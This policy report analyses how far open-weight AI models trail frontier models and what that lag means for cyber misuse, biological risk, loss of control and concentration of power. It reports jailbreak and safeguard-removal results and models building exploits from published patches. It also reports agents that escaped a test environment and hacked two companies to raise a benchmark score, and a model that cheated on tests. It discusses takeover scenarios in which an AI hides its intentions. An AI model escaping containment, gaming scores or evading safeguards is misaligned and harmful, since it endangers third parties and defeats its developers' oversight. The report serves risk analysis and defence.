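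Governments and companies can change the value the lag returns to. If chip controls and better defences lowered the 0.5 in the example to 0.3, the lag would settle at seven months instead of five. Only half of that increase would happen in the first seven months, so restrictions from autumn 2026 might not have half their effect until the following spring or summer. The open-weight lag also depends on whether the best followers publish their weights. If Beijing withdrew its support for open weights, or Moonshot found that it earned more by keeping its models closed, the lag could double even if Chinese developers stayed as close to the frontier as before.

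## What the lag means for misuse and cyber defence

When a closed model gains a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, its developer can choose who uses it. An open-weight model usually gains the same skill some months later, and then anyone can use it. During those months, closed developers can charge high prices, and everyone else can prepare for what criminals will soon be able to do.

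### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Developers of closed models protect them in layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use and ban accounts. Everything except the refusals happens on the developer's servers. A developer can publish its classifiers along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can leave them off.

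A model's trained refusals come with its weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, sometimes by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that standard tests often miss the change. Casper and colleagues think enough further training can defeat any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

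Recent open-weight models had weak safeguards even before anyone altered them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other testers had similar results. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). These results partly reflect how much effort Z.ai put into safeguards, so a more careful developer could do better.

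### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes a way to use the lag. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. To follow the frontier, a government can watch the few developers with the most computing power. But stopping terrorists from attacking a power grid requires controlling a fixed level of capability, which becomes cheaper to reach every year.

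She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. At first inspectors could track the large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. A permanent ban on dangerous AI models would likewise become more invasive and less effective as the models became easier to build.

Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Defenders can use the best models to find software flaws before attackers do. They can also prepare without AI, for example by training water company staff or planning how to recover from a large attack.

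Her argument implies a simple rule. Let D be the time a defence takes, L the lag, and W the head start defenders get from forecasting the danger before any model has it. Society is exposed for

D − (L + W)

months, or not at all if the result is negative. If a defence takes nine months and the lag is five, attackers have four months in which to exploit the gap. Toner favours lengthening the buffer at both ends, with short delays before open release and better forecasts. Two months of each would close the gap in this example.

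Here, the lag runs from when defenders get access to the closed model to when someone publishes comparable weights. In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in mid-August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two more weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. That made the lag a little under five months. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used this time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found.

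### The buffer in each future

If AI capabilities plateau, defenders can finish fixing the flaws that models are able to find. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have had the advantage because software is too large to defend comprehensively with older tools, but that the number of places to attack is finite. A model of fixed ability can find only some of the flaws in a program. Once developers have fixed those, an attacker with the same model will find few others. New code brings new flaws, but developers can check it with the same model before they ship it.

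Under rapid growth, each new model finds flaws that the last one missed. The buffer is as long as before, but capability rises further during it. Lyptus Research measured the time horizon of AI models on 291 hacking tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, this horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models trail by about 5.7 months. Frontier models therefore have about twice the time horizon of open-weight models, and defenders have one doubling period to prepare. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same buffer would contain almost three doublings, a roughly sevenfold increase.

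New dangers can also arrive before defenders have dealt with the old ones. Suppose defenders can work on only one danger at a time, each takes them four months, and the lag is five months. If a new danger appears at the frontier every six months, they always finish with a month to spare. Here is what happens if one appears every three months:

| Danger | Appears at the frontier | Reaches open-weight models | Defence finished | Time exposed |
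|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 5 | Month 4 | None |
| Second | Month 3 | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| Third | Month 6 | Month 11 | Month 12 | 1 month |
| Fourth | Month 9 | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months |
| Fifth | Month 12 | Month 17 | Month 20 | 3 months |

Each defence takes less time than the lag, as the rule requires, but defenders still fall behind because new dangers arrive faster than they can build defences. They finish by month 20 if capability levels off after the fifth danger, but if it keeps growing, the tenth danger leaves society exposed for eight months. Toner expects something like this if AI advances very quickly, with several new threats arriving at once amid economic and political upheaval, and says she wouldn't like our chances.

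Growth also helps defenders. If better models cut the work on each danger from four months to three, the backlog stops growing. Defenders with frontier models also stay ahead of attackers with open-weight ones as long as growth continues, but if it plateaus, both sides soon have the same tools. Toner thinks relying on this lead can work to some extent. But a frontier model doesn't protect a hospital with ten-year-old software if nobody there uses the model.

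### How far behind open-weight models are at hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) based its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month cyber lag on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, ranging in difficulty from 18 that a technically minded beginner could do to eight that require ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

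CAISI (2026) agrees with the lower end of that range, since it found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI trusts its network results less than its results on narrow tasks because it has only a few networks. It also warned that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

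Kimi K3 fell short in an early test of that. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measured how far it got towards a working attack. They also ran it ten times on The Last Ones. The exact scores in the first row are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

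| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on developing exploits | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer couldn't have got those results from them. Distillation may explain K3's weakness, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests.

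K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten runs, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models. That is a big difference for a company buying a reliable agent and a smaller one for a criminal, who can try again. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, seven attempts give a better-than-even chance of at least one success, and 22 give a 90% chance. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The simulation is easier to attack than a real network because it has no defenders, a deliberate way in and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, the first failed attempt might prevent the next. K3's true success rate could also be well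 above or below 10%, since it was tested in only ten runs.

GLM-5.3 came a month later and did much better. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the same set of Chrome flaws, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both failed completely. So an open-weight model had repeated at least part of April's jump within five months.

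Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based Epoch AI's longer estimate of the cyber lag on the same model, GLM-5.3. That estimate puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the cyber frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both results can be right, because Epoch AI's cyber index averages many skills and GLM-5.3 may be better at building exploits than at the others. For planning defences, the first skill that open-weight models acquire matters more than their average across skills.

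Some of GLM-5.3's scores may overstate its ability. It completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. But in a separate test of finding flaws planted in public code, code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Remembered code would help much less with unfamiliar software. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic's researchers also used the model to find previously unknown flaws in a browser, which it combined into a working attack.

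### Fixes that show attackers where to look

Mozilla's work on Firefox with Mythos Preview is the best example so far of defenders using a buffer well. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits this partly to better models and partly to better ways of steering them and filtering their output. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agrees that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

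Security fixes are slow to reach users. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear there before users receive the update that contains it, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Anthropic explained in June that turning fixes into attacks used to require scarce experts. It reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes in about twelve hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* adds that the first was ready within an hour of the fix going public, 18 days before the repaired version of Firefox shipped.

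By October, an open-weight model could also turn published fixes into working attacks before users had the updates. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of the model built an attack from two known Chrome flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention.

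For flaws like these, the five-month buffer no longer exists. Once a fix is released, attackers need only hours to exploit the flaw, while users take weeks to install the update. A model that writes fixes faster hardly helps, because it doesn't shorten that delay. Suppose it takes 60 days to find a flaw, 30 to write the fix and 90 for most users to install it. If AI makes the first two steps ten times as fast, the total falls from 180 days to 99, but it cannot fall below 90 unless users install updates sooner.

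The patching workload is also growing. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Many of these are successes for defenders, but someone still has to install every fix.

### Whether the damage has arrived

A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how to misuse the open-weight model GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open-weight models matter more than restricted ones because nobody can watch what people do with them. He thinks most cybercrime has no single bottleneck that AI could remove, but that a private agent could help at every stage.

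The gap between open-weight and frontier models may no longer matter for routine crime, because both are now capable enough for it. Lawfare describes an attacker with little apparent skill who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let them work out the details. It adds that an open-weight Qwen model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same.

The catastrophe that some people expected hadn't happened by the autumn. Weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October", and there were reports of more hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous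 about it, and conceded that "fine" undersells a period of expensive and turbulent adjustment.

Lambert is right that people who predicted disaster made a testable claim. It is too early to judge that claim, because a few weeks is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and we can't tell from a rise in reported hacks which models the attackers used, if any. He also points out that a flaw is only one part of an attack. The Firefox attack that Ament and colleagues built lets a web page copy files from a visitor's computer, but a criminal still has to get people to visit the page.

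### Biology

By August 2025, open-weight models had almost caught up with closed models on at least one biology test. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, it tested the model on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that laboratory work requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The top models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's researchers concluded that publishing the weights could add new biological risks.

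A gap of 1.2 points doesn't show how close a would-be terrorist was to a weapon, because these tests only ask for answers. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and weeks of work in which many things can go wrong. A hacker, by contrast, can find out within minutes whether an exploit works. In a recent randomised trial in a laboratory, AI seemed to help people with particular tasks but had no significant effect on whether they completed all three core tasks. Models have improved quickly, so that result may not last. On a virology test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, an early version of GPT-5.5 outscored all the human experts who had taken it.

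UK AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other skills, so open-weight models may not reach that level on the cyber timetable. Developers also can't easily prove that a model is safe to publish. According to Zhang, even after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction.

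A software company can fix a flaw in days, but new vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take years, so D is much longer for biological threats than any lag in this report. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun, because models were close to helping novices make known pathogens. A buffer of five months, or even a year, would have run out before most large programmes could finish.

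That leaves defences at the physical steps, such as Toner's example of screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening works equally well whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open-weight one or a textbook, so its value doesn't depend on the lag. It would lose value if AI let people get the same result from ordinary supplies, which is a more serious worry under rapid growth than on a plateau.

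Biology is also where developers have the best chance of building a safeguard that lasts after release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite research in which this filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology and took less than 1% of the computing used for training. But OpenAI tried a version on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic. It may not work at all for hacking, because defending a program takes much the same knowledge as attacking it. A stronger model might also infer the missing knowledge from harmless data, so nobody knows how well filtering would work as models become more capable.

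### The dispute over restricting release

Özcan and colleagues want developers to release weights in tiers, with more openness for models that have been shown to be safe. Currently, one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equally capable one after hardly any testing. Z.ai's two-week delay was a small step in this direction. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. A single Firefox fix took 18 days to reach users, so a two-week delay can't have helped defenders much.

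In reply, Z.ai told Reuters' Baptista and Chen that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source software makers and small security teams, not only to a few closed developers. Programmes such as Glasswing do leave most defenders out. An organisation that can't join one gets no buffer, because it receives the new capability on the same day as the attackers.

When OpenAI's models tried to break into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic, Papadatos, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue seems right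 about organisations like Hugging Face, which has many people who know how to use such a model, and Papadatos about most potential victims, which have none.

Other opponents of restriction doubt that it would reduce misuse at all. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that if governments limit access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unofficial copies, where oversight is weaker. *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that the Claude Fable 5 shutdown in June created an opening for GLM-5.2. That is good evidence that ordinary customers move elsewhere, but weaker evidence about criminals, who would prefer an unmonitored model whatever the rules were.

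Gomes would rather put controls in the hardware, with chips that can verify what people run on them. This would take years, because the chips already in use lack such features, and it raises questions about surveillance. Toner doubts that controls in chips could stop terrorists, because a given capability needs less and less hardware, though she thinks they might help countries verify agreements about frontier AI. The controls could still delay terrorists, because models that fit on a consumer chip are well behind the best open-weight ones.

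The main obstacle to restricting open-weight models is that no single government can do it. An American ban on publishing weights wouldn't have stopped China's Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3. The White House's new voluntary scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models.

If capabilities plateau, the case for openness is strong. A delay is useful while defenders work through a finite list of flaws, but once they have finished, restriction would mostly keep cheap defensive tools from people who need them. The case for delay is better under rapid growth, because each release gives attackers a bigger jump in capability, but delay alone is not enough. In the earlier example with a new danger every three months, holding back every open-weight release by two months would fully protect society from the third and fourth dangers and cut the exposure from the fifth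 to one month. After that, the exposure would grow by a month with each new danger, as before. Only faster defence or slower progress at the frontier would stop it growing.

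## What the lag means for loss of control and concentration of power

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody had told them to. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This was a small case of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and the developers don't stop them in time. The worst case people worry about is a takeover by systems much more capable than humans.

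An aligned model reliably does what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. If an open-weight model turns out not to be aligned, nobody can switch off all the copies. The lag gives some warning of that danger, because problems may appear in frontier models first, but it also limits how long a careful developer can pause before open-weight models catch up.

### Alexander's six months of warning

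The blogger Scott Alexander thinks open-weight models add little to the risk of a takeover. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he says the best closed models have been about six months ahead of open-weight ones for several years and will probably stay that far ahead. He argues that if closed models are aligned and open-weight ones are dangerous, the aligned models will have about six months to warn people, prepare and plan. He expects defenders to keep the advantage even after that.

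Alexander is neutral on open weights. He doubts they will last, but he wouldn't spend political effort on banning them now, because he expects misuse to cause smaller disasters first, which would frighten governments into acting. A clever AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people have to prepare for that in advance.

His argument depends on closed models being aligned, but he writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

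If they are right, the first uncontrollable AI will probably be a closed model, months before an open-weight model matches it. Open-weight models would then be the smaller problem, but the six-month lag would provide little useful warning, because nobody could rely on a misaligned model's behaviour to reveal the danger. A plateau in capability would help, because researchers could keep working on models of the same ability instead of having to align a more capable one every few months, as they would under rapid growth.

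The lead also has to last, which it has done on average but not for every skill. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Axios notes that this was higher than the scores of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both at developing exploits. The warning time is also shorter than the lead, because it starts only when someone recognises a danger and tells others. If that takes two months, a five-month lead gives three months of warning. In September, OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public.

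If frontier capabilities plateau, open-weight models catch up within months, but by then there are no new capabilities to prepare for. If rapid growth continues, people have the same warning time but must prepare for a bigger jump in capabilities.

### Whether better models can contain worse ones

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has made a stronger version of Alexander's claim about defence. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* criticised the scenario for saying almost nothing about open-weight models. Kokotajlo replied that once AI is rapidly improving itself, a model a year behind would be effectively irrelevant. Governments and companies would have an "army of superintelligences", which would probably find any terrorists using an open-weight model and could limit the damage if an attack happened anyway. He stressed that he wasn't confident.

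Kokotajlo's reply assumes a huge difference in capability. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-year lag gives the frontier a tenfold lead in time horizon. A five-month lag gives it only a 2.6-fold lead, which is useful but far from an army of superintelligences. If the doubling time fell to one month, a five-month lag would mean a 32-fold lead, and his picture would be much more plausible. On a plateau, the frontier would have no lead in time horizon, so defenders would need more chips, better access or more people.

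Even a large lead may not help where attacking is much easier than defending. In Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, Amodei disputes that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He worries that capable models could be used to turn viruses into weapons quickly, using widely available materials, while defence would take years at best. A superintelligent AI planning the defence might shorten that time, but it would still need factories to make vaccines and people willing to take them.

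The critic asked how a rogue AI with 2027's best capabilities could be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning in 2028. Plans for keeping AI under control mostly rely on a few developers taking precautions, but anyone can run a downloaded model without them, and some people will deliberately let it act freely.

The number of operators makes loss of control hard to avoid. If five closed developers each have a 1% chance of losing control of a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. If 10,000 people run open-weight agents and each has a 0.1% chance, about ten will lose control that year. In this made-up example, the open-weight operators are ten times as careful as the closed developers but still have far more accidents.

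The risk of losing control depends heavily on what an escaped model could do. OpenAI's Dean Ball described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that rogue AI is a real concern but argues that models wouldn't gain much power by spreading across the internet. It gives more weight to the risk of AI systems seizing power from inside influential institutions, where closed models are more likely to be used.

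The second view seems right for today's open-weight models. A copy of Kimi K3 needs at least eight expensive chips, so it can't run unnoticed on ordinary laptops. Under rapid growth, an escaped model would also have to compete for paid work with better ones. The hardware limit weakens as smaller models improve, and on a plateau the escaped model would no longer face better competitors.

Another of Alexander's reasons not to worry is that people can use an open-weight model but can't improve on it without a frontier developer's resources. This is only partly true. One commenter on the critic's post describes how $4,500 of extra training made a very small model competitive with frontier models at school mathematics, although it was hopeless at everything else. Improving a model across the board still takes far more chips than most people have, and automated research would remove the need for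 expert staff before the need for chips.

### How long a leader can pause

A developer that finds a serious problem may want to pause to fix it, but each month it pauses cuts its lead by a month if its rivals don't pause too. A developer five months ahead would be two months ahead after a three-month pause and one month behind after a six-month pause.

A company that pauses alone, though, will probably fall behind a closed rival before open-weight models catch up, because OpenAI and Anthropic together release a leading model about every seven weeks. If all closed developers paused together, the open-weight lag would limit how long they could pause before losing their lead.

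This is why many people in the industry want governments involved. In July, employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* stresses that the signatories want the option to slow down later, not a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

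Axios calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all developers slowed down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applies the same reasoning to countries and says the United States can't pause because China won't.

In June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause. heise online's *Skynet scenario* reports its warning that less cautious developers could otherwise use the time to catch up. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* adds that the company wanted the leading labs to take part and to be able to show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, doubted that the call was genuine. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a pause that left out Chinese open-weight developers could last only about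 as long as their lag before they caught up.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts safety plans by how much time developers would have. With strong international cooperation, they might have ten years. If the US government secured a lead for them, they might have one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have two to nine months, which it could use to make AI systems just trustworthy enough to take over the safety work. Today's five-month lag falls within that last range.

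Redwood Research also says that a careful developer might willingly let another company overtake it. That makes sense if the other company is at least as careful, but much less sense if that company publishes its weights after little testing.

A pause may leave the leaders with more of their lead than L − P suggests, because followers learn from the leaders and slow down as they get closer. In the illustrative rule from the discussion of why the lag is so steady, a follower covers 0.5 + 0.1 × L months of progress each month. If the leaders stopped, it would need almost seven months to close a five-month gap. After a three-month pause the leaders would still be 2.4 months ahead, and seven months after resuming they would be 3.7 months ahead. So they could give up part of their lead and later regain some of it, but only if pausing doesn't let followers build a research advantage of their own.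 That risk is bigger once AI does most of the research.

The delays of 2026 are weak evidence that frontier developers can stop briefly without open-weight models catching up. OpenAI paused part of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Claude Fable 5.2 was still ahead of the best open-weight model on Raschka's tracker on 3 December 2026. The evidence is weak because export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's models but not necessarily its research, and because none of these delays lasted close to five months.

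A month's pause may also allow more alignment research than it used to. One person thezvi quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers. If those researchers now work three times as fast, they can do in a five-month pause what used to take 15 months. thezvi doubts that companies will often be willing to give up their whole lead.

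### Who pays for safety work

Commoditisation could leave closed developers with less money for safety. Suppose a company spends 5% of its gross profit on safety. If that profit is $1.7 billion a month, roughly Anthropic's figure for the second quarter, the safety budget is $85 million a month. If competition halves the profit, the budget falls to $42.5 million.

A plateau in capability would also give the company longer to spend it. Here is what that company could spend on safety between one major jump in capability and the next, using made-up intervals:

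| Future | Monthly safety budget | Time between jumps | Total per jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth, high margins | $85 million | 6 months | $510 million |
| Slow progress, thin margins | $42.5 million | 18 months | $765 million |
| Rapid growth, thin margins | $42.5 million | 6 months | $255 million |

Slower progress more than makes up for the smaller budget in this example. The bottom row is the worrying case, and it could happen if most buyers stopped paying for better models while investors or governments kept funding their development. Safety teams would then have neither the money nor the time they need.

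The 5% share might change too. thezvi believes the leading companies invest far too little in alignment and would benefit commercially from investing more, because customers would use AI more widely. If so, thin margins might push them to make agents more dependable. But that incentive applies mainly to faults customers notice, and research on models that don't exist yet is easier to cut.

### When open-weight models limit the leaders' power

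Under rapid growth, a few companies or governments have capabilities that nobody else will have for months. Supporters of open weights see downloadable models as a check on those companies and governments. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that those models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Alexander says only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property, and he compares the alternative to serfdom under a few companies.

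How good a check they are depends on what people need them for and how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose the leader's model can complete a task that takes a person a 40-hour working week. This is what everyone else's model can do if it is five months behind:

| Doubling time of the frontier | Leader's time horizon | Open-weight time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau (after five months) | 40 hours | 40 hours |
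| 12 months | 40 hours | 30 hours |
| 3.6 months | 40 hours | 15 hours |
| 2 months | 40 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 month | 40 hours | about 1 hour |

Open-weight models are most useful as a check on power when people need a certain level of capability rather than the best. A newspaper can search leaked documents without a better model than the government it is investigating has. A business whose AI supplier cuts it off can keep operating with any model that is good enough for its work. A closed developer that raises prices too far, or imposes political rules its users won't accept, will lose them to open-weight models. These protections hold even if the best closed models are fairly far ahead.

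Open-weight models do much less to spread power in a direct contest, such as hacking, financial trading or war, where the better model may win most of the time. A model that can complete 40-hour tasks might be close to even with one that can complete 30-hour tasks, but not with one limited to one-hour tasks. The leader can also run more copies. If one side has a million chips and the other has eight, they are far from equal even with the same weights, so power could stay concentrated among hardware owners even if AI capabilities plateau.

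If someone needs T months to turn a lead into lasting control, open-weight models can help stop them only if T is longer than L. A company that wants to dominate an industry will probably need years. A group trying to seize a government might need only days, so getting the same model five months later wouldn't help the public.

Open weights also do nothing to check the power of whoever holds a secret model. Amodei's main fear, in Anthropic's statement, is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or severe repression. He considers it irrelevant whether those models have open weights, since the most dangerous one might be given secretly to an army. His remedy, keeping advanced chips out of China, would leave American companies and their government with more of the power, so people outside the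 United States would still face a concentration of power.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and supporter of open models, proposes in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that the developer of the top model should give everyone else access but not use it for its own frontier research. Howard says Anthropic does the reverse, which advances the frontier and widens the imbalance of power. His plan would spread power, but he is wrong that it would "by definition" stop the frontier from advancing, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one, and then a third company could do the same.

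A longer lag gives people more time to prepare for dangerous models, but it also gives the leaders more time with capabilities nobody else can match. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests an ideal lag of a year or two, with a compulsory delay before release if open-weight models seem likely to catch up. At the current 3.6-month doubling time, a one-year lag means a tenfold ratio and a two-year lag a hundredfold one, so a year's lag makes less sense as a compromise than it did when progress was slower.

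### What open-weight developers do about safety

Open-weight models may be close behind the frontier in capability, but their developers' safety practice is further behind. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in the evaluation, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. UK AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

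Refusals mostly protect against misuse. For loss of control, it matters more that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Such a framework explains which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the company checked how the model behaves when it detects no monitoring. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* says developers of the most popular open-weight models report little about their safety work, and do so inconsistently.

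Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. Axios reports that the company initially gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Closed developers aren't uniformly careful either. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Governments haven't filled the gap. In August, the White House told American companies that its voluntary testing scheme wouldn't cover Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds that open-weight models might still face review later if their capabilities jump. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher cited by The Next Web, thinks Chinese rules focus more on political content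 and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

The American exemption matters less for measuring capability than for checking alignment. If testers find that a closed model can break into networks, they can expect an open-weight model to do so a few months later, but if they find that Claude behaves well, they learn nothing about how Kimi will behave at the same level of capability. That is a good argument for Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for alignment as well as for cyber and biological risks. He admits that such testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi similarly objects to proposed legislation, arguing that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model.

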